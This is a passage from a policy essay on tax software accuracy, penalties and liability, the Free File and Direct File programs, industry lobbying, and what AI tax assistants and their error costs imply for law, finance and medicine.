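IRS and industry officials argued that companies already have a strong financial reason to make reliable software. Intuit told its investors that a system failure could send customers back to paper. GAO replied that the IRS had never estimated the risks of relying on tax software and so could not know whether an assessment would be worth the cost.

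The officials' argument is strongest for failures that customers notice, such as an outage on the filing deadline. But if an unclear question leads a handyman to leave out his cash jobs, he gets a larger refund and has no reason to complain. As of 2009, the IRS had not researched whether software affects how accurately people report.

Testing the guidance is harder than testing the arithmetic, because the result depends on how people understand the questions. TIGTA and the National Taxpayer Advocate had tried invented cases in commercial programs and found possible weaknesses. GAO warned that a few chosen cases could not show the software's overall effect or how taxpayers use it. A better test would give ordinary people a set of facts and see what they enter, as Cauble did with the IRS's online tool.

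A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't send the IRS a return, so an acceptance test for returns would never cover it.

### Reviewing the return

If nobody tests the guidance, the user has to catch its mistakes. An experiment by Reed and colleagues gives some idea of how well people can do this. In early 2024, 146 taxpayers each prepared their returns three ways, using a licensed professional, one of the three leading commercial programs and the IRS's fillable forms, in random order. The fillable forms do basic arithmetic but lack the questions found in commercial software. The participants lived in Texas, which has no state income tax, and the researchers excluded anyone who was self-employed or had investments. The researchers paid all the fees.

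| | Tax professional | Commercial program | IRS fillable forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median refund | $333.00 | $252.50 | $220.50 |
| Largest refund | $10,125 | $10,125 | $23,056 |
| Largest bill | $2,781 | $1,552,461 | $28,168 |
| Average fee | $202 | about $5 | none |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 30 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Participants who expected to prefer it | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Participants who chose to file with it | 71% | 20% | 2% |

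The professionals produced the largest median refund, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate, because Reed and colleagues did not work out anyone's correct return. Most of the preparers in GAO's undercover visits overstated the refund.

One participant's return from the commercial program showed a tax bill of $1,552,461. That must be wrong, because the highest income among the participants was $328,999. The article doesn't explain the figure or report whether the participant noticed the error.

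Smaller errors are harder to notice. For 43 percent of participants, the professional and the commercial program calculated different amounts. Both applied the same law to the same person, so at least one must have been wrong. Some differences may have been small, but these were about the simplest returns possible, averaging fewer than two forms. People whose two results disagreed were no less willing to file.

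A person who reviews a return needs some idea of what the result should be. Only 46 percent of participants were willing to estimate their refund before they started. After the researchers removed extreme cases, the estimates differed from the professional's figure by $511 on average and from the commercial program's by $578.

People who rated their own knowledge of tax preparation higher did not estimate more accurately. Higher ratings went with larger errors, with a correlation of 0.26 when measured against the professional's figure and 0.24 against the program's, but both results could be due to chance. With fewer than 60 estimates, the study could easily have missed a modest link in either direction.

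The two filers who caught TurboTax's faults each had another return to compare with the program's. Most of Reed's participants had no figure in mind to compare. Many said afterward that they valued the professional because they could ask questions and have terms explained. A preparer who hears a confused question can also discover that the customer has misunderstood something, but a program that receives only the customer's answer cannot.

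After fees, participants would have ended up with an average of $500 using the commercial program and $351 using the professional, but most chose the professional when someone else was paying. They ranked the two about equally when asked which method they would use in future.

### The taxpayer pays first

Suppose Nina claims her son and the IRS decides that he lived mostly with his father. She has to repay the $5,300 with interest, whether she used software, a chatbot or an accountant. She was never entitled to the $5,300, so she loses only the interest and any penalty.

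The IRS can add 20 percent to an underpayment that results from negligence, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*. On Nina's underpayment, the penalty would be $1,060. The same rate applies without a finding of negligence when a return understates the tax by more than both $5,000 and 10 percent of the correct amount. In a 2026 Tax Court case, the IRS had rejected all of one taxpayer's business expenses. For one of the two years at issue, it sought $7,896 in tax and a $1,579 penalty.

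Taxpayers can avoid the penalty if they had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) explains that the regulations allow for an honest misunderstanding of the facts or the law, an isolated arithmetic or copying error, and reliance on a qualified adviser. So a customer who followed an accountant's bad advice may owe the tax but not the penalty. Taxpayers have often argued that following a program's advice should count the same way.

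### Blaming the software in court

The Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, has usually rejected this argument. In *Bunney* (2000) it wrote that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it". *Reliance on tax software does not let taxpayer off the hook* (Smalley, 2017) describes a later case in which the court quoted that line. The taxpayer, an insurance consultant named Barry Bulakites, had deducted interest on a $500,000 loan, about $50,000 a year in payments to his former wife, and a large loss from an earlier year.

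Bulakites said TurboTax had lured him into some of these claims. But he had no paperwork for the loan, his written separation agreement required much smaller payments to his former wife than he had made, and he couldn't document the loss. The program could not detect any of these problems. The court upheld the penalties.

In 2025 the court considered the case of Dealers Auto Auction, an Arizona company that had to report cash payments of more than $10,000 to the IRS. After breaking the rule in an earlier year, the company bought software to prevent errors, but the IRS said that the company still missed many reports and charged it $118,140. According to Gray Reed, the IRS argued that a software failure can never excuse a taxpayer, and the court rejected that "blanket assertion".

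The company still lost because it could not show that the software had failed. It offered no evidence about how it had installed and used the program or trained its staff. Its reports had fallen from 212 in 2014 to 116 in 2016, and it couldn't explain why this drop should have seemed reasonable. A company that wants to blame its software therefore needs records of how it set up and used the program, which few households would keep.

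A few decisions have favored taxpayers. Parker Tax Publishing's *Reasonable Cause Defense Based on Bad TurboTax Advice Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cites *Olsen* (2011), in which the Tax Court accepted that a taxpayer had relied on tax software in good faith. *Olsen* was a summary opinion, which the Tax Court issues in small cases and which does not bind later courts.

*Huang v. United States*, a 2025 case that Parker Tax Publishing reports, involves the same defense in different circumstances. Jiaxing Huang received large gifts from her parents abroad in 2015 and 2016. The recipient of such a gift must report it on Form 3520, even though no tax is due on it. Farrell Fritz's *Failure to File IRS Form 3520* describes her complaint, which alleges that TurboTax told users they didn't need to report such gifts. She learned of the requirement in 2018 and filed promptly, but the IRS penalized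 her for filing late.

A federal court in California refused to dismiss her claim that she had reasonable cause, but it has not decided whether she is right. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS's Penalty Policy for Foreign Gifts Discourages Compliance* notes that it remains unsettled when information from TurboTax counts as advice.

Bulakites had entered deductions he couldn't support. Huang alleges that the program misstated the law, and the line from *Bunney* about wrong inputs doesn't address that claim. If she proves it, the misstatement was a fault shared by everyone who was shown it, and the IRS's acceptance test, as GAO described it, would not have caught it.

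Such a mistake can also cost far more than an arithmetic error. The penalty for a late Form 3520 is 5 percent of the gift for each month, up to 25 percent. In *Zhang v. IRS* (2026), another TurboTax user received $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China, so her penalty could have reached $71,777. Thomson Reuters' *Foreign Gift Penalty Suit Partially Survives IRS Attempt to Dismiss* (2026) reports that a judge let her argue that she had reasonable cause but dismissed her claim that the penalty was unconstitutionally large.

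### What preparers and software companies risk

A paid preparer can share the cost of a mistake. If a preparer takes an unreasonable position that lowers the tax on a return, the penalty is $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is more. For willful or reckless conduct, it rises to $5,000 or three-quarters of the fee, whichever is more. At an office that charges $200 a return, the first penalty would equal the fees from at least 5 returns, and the second the fees from at least 25. The two preparers in GAO's visits who knowingly left out the mechanic's side income would have risked the larger penalty on a real return.

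The IRS can punish uncredentialed tax preparers for misconduct but can't require them to get a license first. It based its 2010 testing and education requirements on an 1884 law that lets the Treasury regulate people who represent others before it. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that preparing a return doesn't count as representing someone. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an IRS alert, explains the distinction to tax professionals.

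Software companies face different penalties. GAO reported in 2009 that the rules against disclosing taxpayers' information treat tax software developers as preparers. A developer who knowingly or recklessly misuses that information can go to prison for up to a year, and the civil penalty for other violations was $250 each, up to $10,000 a year. GAO listed no comparable penalty for developers whose software leads users to calculate the wrong tax.

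Companies accept some responsibility by contract. Intuit has long promised to pay penalties and interest caused by TurboTax's calculation errors, and it covered customers' penalties after the 2007 outage. Reed and colleagues note that commercial software generally includes protection only at extra cost, and that IRS forms come with none.

A calculation guarantee covers the part of the return least likely to be wrong. It would pay nothing to a waitress who left out her tips, though it would help in a case like the Minnesota marriage credit. A wrong explanation, like the one Huang describes, may not count as a calculation error.

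### When an accountant uses AI

On June 24, 2026, the IRS office that enforces professional conduct issued its first guidance on generative AI, according to Syracuse Law Review's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* (2026). The guidance applies Circular 230, the existing rules for accountants, lawyers, enrolled agents and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS, and adds no new ones. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* quotes its main message, that technology is "a powerful tool, not a substitute for professional judgment".

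*Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* (Current Federal Tax Developments, 2026) lists the duties of tax practitioners who use AI. They must check the facts, citations and calculations in anything AI drafts before it reaches a client or the IRS, and they must understand how the tool works and where it tends to fail. Firms need training, procedures for handling data and a way to vet outside products. An accountant who bills for hours that AI saved may be breaking the rule on fees.

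The strictest point is about written advice, which must rest on reasonable assumptions. Relying on an AI system's answer may be unreasonable if practitioners can't tell how the system reached it, so they should verify its drafts independently. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model reaches an answer, so in practice an accountant has to be able to support the advice without the model.

This makes clear who is responsible but doesn't ensure a good review. A good review depends on the accountant still having the skill and time to find the mistakes, and junior staff like those in Choi and Xie's study may be the least likely to have both.

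Clients can also pay for a poor review. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* (2026) describes *Clinco*, a Tax Court case involving legal authorities that AI had invented, and warns that such citations can cause a taxpayer's case to fail. According to Gray Reed, no case has settled whether relying on an accountant who used AI counts as reasonable cause. If it doesn't, clients could owe a penalty because their accountant used a tool they didn't know about.

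The guidance also leaves out most of the people who might give bad AI advice. Because of the *Loving* ruling, the rules generally don't cover unenrolled preparers, who make up much of the trade. They also don't apply to a company whose chatbot answers the public directly. TaxProf Blog's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* (2026) reports that the IRS plans to merge its professional conduct office with the one that handles return preparers. The merger could simplify enforcement, but extending the rules would take a new law.

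### When a taxpayer asks a chatbot

The government has responded to AI tax advice mainly with warnings. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) quotes the IRS telling taxpayers not to rely on AI for complex tax questions and to verify any calculations. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) gave a similar warning after leading tax companies added AI assistants to their products.

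AI developers give warnings too. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 on a tax problem at its launch, co-founder Greg Brockman reminded viewers that GPT was not a certified tax professional and that they should check with their adviser.

These warnings are sensible, but they make it harder for a taxpayer who ignores them to avoid a penalty. The taxpayer has to show good faith, and the IRS could answer that both the government and the chatbot had said to ask a professional. People who can't afford a professional would then bear the whole cost of a wrong answer, unless the chatbot company's contract made it cover some of that cost.

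Government chatbots raise the same problem. *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (2025) reports that a California tax department was adopting generative AI to help its staff answer taxpayers' questions. The department's replies suggested that people could challenge wrong information only if they had received it in writing, which would exclude anyone who got it by telephone.

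### Putting a price on errors

A company could instead promise to pay for its assistant's mistakes and include the expected cost in its price. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* calculates what that price would have to be. Its researchers gave language models 100 invented tax cases and assigned a cost to each answer:

- If the answer was too high, the cost was the whole amount the taxpayer would overpay.
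- If it was too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10 percent of the correct tax, the cost was 20 percent of the shortfall, to match the penalty.
- If the system declined to answer, the cost was $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing, because the taxpayer would have to go elsewhere.
- Any other answer cost nothing.

The average of these costs is the lowest price the company could charge and still cover its customers' losses, excluding the cost of running the model, which was under $1 a case. If the system referred every case to an expert, the price would need to be $270.

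The researchers tried two ways of deciding when to refer a case. In one, the model wrote a small program in a logic language, and the system declined if the program would not run. In the other, the model answered twice, and the system declined unless both answers matched.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Referred | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 works out the tax | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
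| o3 writes a program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 works out the tax | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two matching answers | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 |
| GPT-5 writes a program, with the law already in code | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-5, same method, two matching programs | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since written nearly faultless tax programs. Pricing the mistakes is still useful, because it shows that the number of mistakes is a poor guide to their cost. A smaller DeepSeek model got 38 cases right, against o3's 56, yet its average cost was $505, less than a tenth of o3's. A few very large errors can cost more than many small ones. If one customer in 146 really paid a bill like the $1,552,461 in Reed's study, that alone would add more than $10,000 to the average.

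Asking for a second answer cut the cost by more than two-thirds for DeepSeek-R1 but nearly doubled it for GPT-5 with the law already in code. Each referral adds $2.70 to the average, so GPT-5's five extra referrals added $13.50, which is the entire increase. The second answer removed three wrong answers but saved nothing, because those mistakes cost nothing under this formula. The paper's text attributes the $16 result to matching answers, but its results table shows that a single answer achieved it.

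Those free mistakes are a weakness in the formula. An assistant that understated every customer's tax by $4,900 would have an average cost of zero, while one that overstated it by $300 would cost $300. The researchers acknowledge that the IRS can also penalize negligence, even for errors under $5,000, but they assume that using AI isn't negligent. If the IRS disagreed, each $4,900 error would cost $980.

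The formula also assumes that the expert is always right. Going by GAO's undercover visits, a referral may replace one mistake with another.

By the same reasoning, an assistant should be quicker to send Nina to an expert when it thinks her son doesn't count than when it thinks he does. If it wrongly tells her that he doesn't count, she loses $5,300, so a $270 referral is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 5 percent. If it wrongly tells her that he does, she loses only the $1,060 penalty, so a referral is worthwhile only above about 25 percent.

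This second threshold assumes that the IRS catches every mistake. If it catches one in ten, the expected cost of a wrong yes falls to $106, which is less than the price of a referral even if the assistant is certain to be wrong. A company that paid its customers' penalties would then have no financial reason to refer Nina, and the Treasury would usually lose the $5,300. A wrong no also costs the company little unless the customer finds out, and the IRS sends no bill to people who never claimed a credit.

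## How the industry shaped the rules

Companies that sell tax help have an interest in the rules about filing. Critics of the American industry claim that firms that automate a service required by law gain an interest in keeping it complicated, so that people need help, and private, so that the government doesn't offer the help free. But a company might welcome a simpler tax code and still fight a free government program, and there is much more evidence that companies have fought such programs than that they want a complicated tax code.

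Tax software companies have lobbied lawmakers and officials, made an agreement with the IRS, and advertised "free" products that many people could not use. Lobbying is legal, though companies must disclose what they spend on it. The agreement needed the IRS's signature. Advertising is illegal if it deceives people.

### The promise not to compete

In 2001 the Bush administration proposed a free public tool for filing taxes online. The IRS instead signed an agreement in 2002 with a group of software companies, the Free File Alliance. The companies would let low- and middle-income people file federal returns free with their software, and the IRS promised not to build its own. Zucker (2026), who later worked on a public tool, tells this history in *The story of Direct File and tax access reform* and argues that the companies had good reason to keep the number of free users small.

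The bargain made sense for the IRS at the time. It got more electronic returns without writing any software, and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers said they did not intend to challenge the arrangement. The companies gave up some revenue from poorer customers, but they no longer had to fear a competitor that charged nothing.

The agreement, which still governs the program, sets an income limit meant to make about 70 percent of taxpayers eligible. For 2024 returns the limit was $84,000, according to the Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025). Each company can add its own limits, such as age or military service. The companies can charge for some state returns but can't sell Free File users any extras, and the IRS is responsible for promoting the program. A company therefore earns little from each new Free File user and may lose a paying customer.

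Few people have used Free File. Zucker puts the number at around 3 million a year in the late 2010s, about 2 percent of taxpayers. For 2024, about 2.7 million of the 98 million eligible households used it.

Low use of Free File doesn't prove that the companies steered people away, since many eligible filers want a human preparer or already file free some other way. A TIGTA audit of the 2019 season, which Treasury cites, is stronger evidence. It found that 34.5 million eligible taxpayers used commercial providers outside the program, and 14.1 million of them paid a fee. About 9 million of those who paid said they hadn't known about Free File or how to get to it.

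The companies were partly responsible for that. In April 2019 ProPublica reported that they were hiding their Free File pages from search engines. Two weeks earlier, Representative Richard Neal, a Democrat, had advanced a measure to write the arrangement into law and permanently bar the government from building its own system, according to Defector's *Free, Easy, Dead*. The measure lost momentum after ProPublica's stories. In December 2019 the IRS and the Alliance dropped the IRS's promise not to compete with the companies, though the IRS must still warn them if it plans a rival product.

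H&R Block left Free File in 2020 and Intuit left in 2021. Intuit says it left because of the program's limitations, and that more people used its Free File version in 2019 than in 2018, according to JBizNews' *How a free tax filing system from the government went from 296,000* (2026), a reprint of a Fortune article.

### What "free" meant in the ads

Intuit also advertised TurboTax Free Edition, a separate product for people with simple returns. After state attorneys general investigated its advertising, Intuit agreed in 2022 to pay $141 million in a settlement with all 50 states. The settlement also bars Intuit, the largest company in the market, from rejoining Free File, the government's main free program. Intuit said it already followed most of the advertising practices the states required and expected little effect on its business.

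The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, brought its own case, arguing that the ads were deceptive because most taxpayers did not qualify for the free product. It asked a federal court in California to stop the ads while the case went on. When that failed, the FTC dropped the court case and took its complaint to one of its own administrative judges, who ruled against Intuit. In 2024 the commission upheld that ruling and imposed a 20-year order. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the FTC in court, the order required Intuit to disclose in its ads how many consumers qualified.

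The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (2026) threw out the FTC's order against Intuit on March 20, 2026. Relying on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, it held that an agency's own judge can't decide a claim of deceptive advertising. The FTC must bring such claims in federal court, as Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) explains. The court ruled on who may decide the case and made no finding that Intuit's ads were honest. The states' settlement was separate.

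### Two seasons of Direct File

In 2022 Congress gave the IRS $15 million to study a free public filing system. The IRS then built one, Direct File, which asked users questions much as commercial software does. It opened to the public as a pilot in March 2024, and that May the IRS announced it would be permanent.

| | 2024 season | 2025 season |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | 12 | 25 |
| Households eligible | 19 million | 32 million |
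| Returns accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Share of those eligible | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Reported cost | $31.8 million | $41 million |
| Cost per accepted return | $226 | $138 |

Direct File handled wages, Social Security, unemployment benefits, interest and the main family credits. It did not accept self-employment income, so Nina's delivery income would have ruled her out.

About 90 percent of respondents to an IRS survey in the program's first season rated it excellent or above average, and GAO reported that users found it easier than their previous method. Treasury objects that the survey reached only people who submitted a return. About 395,000 people started a return that season, and only 161,000 submitted one. Some of the people the survey missed must have discovered partway through that the program didn't cover them.

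The two sides report very different costs. Treasury says its figures are too low because they leave out work by IRS lawyers, call centers and other offices. Intuit puts the total at more than $100 million. Moynihan, in *What the death of Direct File tells us about state capacity*, says the program cost $16 million in its final year. That is less than half of Treasury's figure, probably because he counts only part of the work. Treasury's figure for the first season includes $11.6 million for the feasibility study and report to Congress. Without that amount, the cost per return falls from $226 to about $143.

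The cost per return was high mostly because the program had so few users. Before the launch, the IRS had estimated that a program for simple returns would cost $64.3 million a year with 5 million users and $221.3 million with 25 million. That implies a fixed cost of about $25 million plus about $8 for each return, so 296,531 returns would cost about $27 million, or $92 each. The actual cost was about 50% higher. It looks about ten times too high in Treasury's comparison with the IRS's estimates of $9 to $16 a return because those estimates assumed millions of users.

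The formula is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *This Tax Day, Direct File Should Stay Dead* points out that government auditors found no documentation for the data or assumptions the IRS had used.

Treasury calculated that users of the pilot avoided about $5.6 million in filing fees, or $40 each. If each extra return cost $8 and fixed costs stayed at their 2025 level, the fees saved would have covered the program's cost at about 1.2 million returns, four times the number it reached. Both estimates hold only if the users would otherwise have paid. If they could have filed free elsewhere, as the industry says, the program saved them much less.

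Direct File did not run for a third season. The House passed a tax bill in 2025 that would have ended the program, but the Senate's rules forced Congress to remove that provision, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *A Better Way Forward on Tax Filing*. The final law instead gave the IRS $15 million to study replacements. In a report dated October 2 and made public in early November, Treasury announced that the IRS would suspend Direct File. It also promised to promote Free File, hold a summit with the industry, run a new survey and report to Congress again. The IRS told the states that Direct File would not be available in 2026.

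### The industry's case and the replies

David Ransom, a lobbyist for the American Coalition for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that Direct File was "unnecessary, costly and unauthorized". The coalition's members include Intuit and H&R Block. Critics of the program also argue that a tax collector shouldn't prepare returns.

There is a good argument that Direct File was unnecessary. Free File was open to three times as many people, in every state, accepted more complicated returns, and cost the government very little. The industry estimates that companies and preparers handle another 25.8 million federal returns a year for free outside Free File, though the IRS doesn't collect the data to check this.

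Smith and Zucker (2026), in *Reviving Direct File*, reply that Free File sends people to the same companies that Direct File was meant to bypass. Treasury also compares the two programs unevenly. It calls Free File successful, although fewer than 3 percent of eligible people used it after more than 20 years, but cites low participation as a reason to end Direct File, which reached 0.9 percent in its second year.

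The legal objection to Direct File is that Congress paid for a study but never voted to create the program. The IRS funded the program partly with money Congress had given it for modernization and operations, which supporters consider sufficient legal authority. Even if the spending was lawful, the next administration can more easily stop a program that Congress has not established.

David Williams of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance raised the conflict of interest in Fortune (2023), saying that taxpayers want the biggest refund possible and that finding it is not the IRS's job. This is a reasonable worry about a program that decides which questions to ask, because their wording can cost a filer like Nina thousands of dollars even if nobody intends it.

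Vanessa Williamson of the Brookings Institution replies that the IRS makes the final decision on how much tax a person owes, no matter who prepares the return, and that companies that prepare taxes for profit also have a conflict of interest. Outsiders could also search Direct File's published code for questions designed to cheat users, which they can't do with TurboTax.

Both sides also say public opinion is on their side. Treasury emphasizes that fewer than 30 percent of people surveyed in 2022 and 2023 were "very interested" in an IRS tool. Supporters quoted by the Harvard Kennedy School say that more than 70 percent of households are interested. Both figures are consistent with IRS surveys. In 2022, 28 percent of respondents were very interested and another 45 percent were "somewhat" interested. Treasury doubts the "somewhat" answers because the survey offered no neutral option.

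A 2023 survey by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, gave 1,000 taxpayers more specific choices. For a simple return, with every option free, 48 percent chose their current software, 15 percent chose Direct File, and 37 percent chose to have the IRS fill in the return for them. For a complex return, with their current software costing $80, 70 percent chose Direct File. Treasury discusses the first result in its main text and puts the second in an appendix. The answers suggest that people mostly care about price and convenience, and that about half would accept the government's help even when their current software is free.

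Some supporters argue from principle rather than price. The Economic Security Project's *The Future of Tax Filing* (2026) argues that a government that requires people to file owes them a free, public way to do it. Danny Werfel, who ran the IRS when it launched Direct File, wrote in *Direct File’s End Puts Onus on Private Sector to Deliver* that people should have a free way to file online, which private companies could also provide. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a free service is enough when the provider can change its terms or leave, as Intuit and H&R Block left Free File.

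### Did lobbying end Direct File?

Intuit and H&R Block have spent about $103 million on federal lobbying since 2003, according to the article JBizNews reprinted, which uses figures from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. That averages about $4.5 million a year, but they spent a record $7.1 million in 2025, the year Direct File ended. These totals cover every issue the companies lobbied on. Companies disclose the issues but don't divide the spending among them, so the disclosures can't show how much went toward stopping Direct File. Shaw (2025), in *GOP Moves to Kill Direct File Following Intuit’s Lobbying Surge*, describes all of Intuit's $3.72 million for 2024 as spending to kill the program, which is more than the disclosures support.

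The spending doesn't track the outcome closely either. In 2024 Intuit set a company record for spending, yet the IRS made Direct File permanent and doubled the number of states. Intuit spent about $3 million in the first nine months of 2025, only slightly more than in the same part of 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS’ Direct File* (2025). This time the government ended the program. The main difference was that Republicans had won control of the government. Zucker, who has every reason to blame the companies, writes that the program's end was only a matter of time after that election.

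The companies may have influenced Republicans' views. In December 2024, 29 House Republicans asked President-elect Trump to end Direct File on his first day. The American Prospect reports that these members had received $1.8 million from the program's opponents over their careers, and that Intuit gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee. The members' contributions average about $62,000 each. Companies often give to politicians who already agree with them, so the money alone doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

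Republicans could instead have offered a free tax app of their own. Roosevelt Forward's *How the Trump Administration Made Tax Filing Harder—and More Profitable* reports that just after the election, the planners of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting project, floated the idea of one, and shares in Intuit and H&R Block fell. Investors evidently thought a Republican government might compete with the companies. Moynihan (2026), in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, reports that the DOGE official Sam Corcos ordered the IRS to end Direct File after a meeting with industry representatives. If so, the industry had access to him at the right moment, though he might have given the order anyway.

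Comparisons with other programs give mixed evidence on whether industry opposition ended Direct File. Moynihan notes that the Trump administration kept online passport renewal and a repaired student aid form, two digital services that the Biden administration had improved and that no powerful industry opposed. That suggests company opposition made the difference for Direct File. But Zucker reports that many other IRS improvements from the same period lasted no longer than Direct File, although not all of them threatened TurboTax. The IRS and its budget were themselves political targets.

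The industry's influence is easier to see from 2002 to 2019, when the IRS promised in writing not to build a filing program. Party control can't explain that promise, because it held under presidents of both parties and a Democrat tried to make the ban permanent. By 2025, Direct File was a two-year-old program closely associated with one president, and his opponents might have ended it without help from the companies.

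### Whether a free public program ends the business

Germany has both a free government online filing service, ELSTER, and a commercial tax software industry. Since 2014, taxpayers have been able to import much of the information the tax authorities already hold into their returns. Commercial programs such as WISO Steuer can import the same information, and people still pay for them. Many German employees claim work expenses that no employer reports, so a program that explains deductions is still useful to them. If the United States had a public option, its commercial market might be smaller than today's, but it would probably not disappear.

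American companies have lobbied against prefilled returns in particular, according to JBizNews. That fits the claim that they want to keep filing complicated, but it isn't evidence that they want a complicated tax code. Intuit says it supports simplifying the code, and the industry survived the simpler returns that followed the 2017 tax law. Even if easy software encourages complicated law, as Zelenak argues, that could happen without any company asking for it.

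In October 2026, Intuit launched a service that prepares federal returns for free, however complicated they are, and charges $15 for a state return (Bacudo, 2026, *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing*). It can fill in parts of a return from financial data the company already holds. Intuit once charged more for complicated returns, but it would earn nothing extra from them with this service.

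Intuit presumably hopes to earn money from the other financial products on Credit Karma, its personal finance service. An earlier Credit Karma tax product, now Cash App Taxes, worked that way from 2017, making money from users' data, according to Zucker. The new service supports the industry's argument that private companies will provide free filing. But customers give Intuit information about their finances in exchange, and Intuit can change the price at any time.

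### If AI companies give the advice

If people come to rely on AI companies for tax advice, those companies could gain similar interests. So far, lawmakers have focused on who may give advice. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from providing therapy through AI in place of a licensed professional. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress the same year, would let AI systems prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the system.

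Licensed professionals have a reason to support laws like the one in Illinois, and AI companies have a reason to support bills like the one in Congress. They have less to fight over in tax preparation, because most states don't require preparers to have a license, so an AI company can enter the market without a change in the law.

A conflict is more likely if a government offers its own assistant. The tax record suggests that companies would point to their free versions and call the public one a waste of money. They might also offer an agency free access for citizens in return for a promise not to build a competing service. This would repeat the Free File bargain, and the agency would have trouble getting out of it once its own programmers had left. Moynihan adds that government technology contractors have their own reason to oppose agencies that can build their own systems, and an AI company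 could be both a contractor and a rival to the public service.

But a company that sells a general AI assistant, unlike Intuit, earns only a small part of its revenue from tax questions, so it has less to lose from a simpler form or a public program. It might even want the IRS to release taxpayers' information in a form its assistant could read, as German programs can. Companies that depend on tax returns for their revenue would still have the most to lose, and they are adding AI to their products too.

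AI also weakens the argument that a public program costs too much. The IRS could now use language models to write the calculation engine for much less than it once cost. It would still pay for the rest of the system, including customer support, which it had expected to be a major cost of Direct File. A cheaper program would need fewer users to justify its cost, but the companies' other objections would remain.

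## How far the comparison reaches beyond tax

Anyone who uses tax software to predict what language models will do in law, finance or medicine assumes that tax advice resembles other professional advice, that tax software resembles a language model, and that similar causes have similar effects. The third assumption is reasonable if the first two hold, but they are only partly true. Depending on where they fail, predictions based on tax software can be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

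### What made tax easy to automate and check

Programmers had several advantages in tax. The IRS had already broken much of the law into steps on its forms, and most lines on a return have one right figure. People file every year, so they can compare a return with the last one. Chuck Bradford noticed this way that TurboTax had chosen the wrong deduction for him. Third-party reporting also lets the IRS catch many mistakes and write to the taxpayer about them.

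Suppose Nina also wants advice on whether to ask a court for a written custody schedule, what to do with her refund, and whether her son's stomach pain can wait until morning.

| | Tax return | Custody (law) | Refund (finance) | Stomach pain (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forms | Yes | For filing, but not for deciding whether to file | No | No, though doctors learn a standard list of questions |
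| One right answer | On most lines | Rarely | Rarely, apart from rules such as contribution limits | Usually, but nobody may know it yet |
| Outside data on the facts | Wages, interest and more | Little, apart from the father's account | Bank and loan records | An examination and tests |
| Yearly repetition | Yes | No | To some extent | Only for chronic illness |
| Someone who points out mistakes | The IRS, where it can match figures | The judge or the father's lawyer | Almost nobody | Perhaps a doctor, if he gets worse |

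None of the other three has all the advantages of tax, and finance has the least feedback. Someone who follows bad advice about saving may not find out until retirement, and even then can't easily tell whether the poor result came from the advice or the market.

Mistakes in other fields can also be harder to undo. If the IRS disallows Nina's credits, she repays the money with interest. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) collected 65 cases in which American courts found that someone had practiced law without a license. Some of the people who relied on the unlicensed help lost their homes or were deported. These cases went to court, so the harm was probably worse than bad advice usually causes.

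Law comes closest to having a check like the IRS's, because judges and opposing lawyers can look up every case that a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically a fake citation. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, some 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* later gave a total of 1,600 examples from 35 countries.

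These counts could rise because more people use AI, even if each user makes fewer mistakes. They also cover only what courts noticed. A fake citation is the legal equivalent of a processing error, since anyone can find it by checking the document. But if a custody filing leaves out the father's night shifts, every citation may be correct and the judge may never know what is missing. Charlotin told reporters that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits.

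Tax's advantages never covered the whole return, either. They hardly apply to business income, which had one of the highest error rates in GAO's estimates. The questions about Nina's son and her spare room resemble legal or medical ones, because the answers depend on facts only she can supply. The record on those parts of the return is a better guide to other fields than the 1 percent error rate of electronic returns.

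The comparison with tax may be too pessimistic about medicine and financial advice in one respect. A handyman who leaves out his cash jobs gets a bigger refund, but patients and savers gain nothing by misleading a doctor or a financial adviser. They still make honest mistakes or leave things out from embarrassment, but much of the misreporting in tax has no counterpart in those two fields. Law falls somewhere in between, since some clients, such as a parent in a custody dispute, have reasons to slant their account.

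### Fixed rules and generated text

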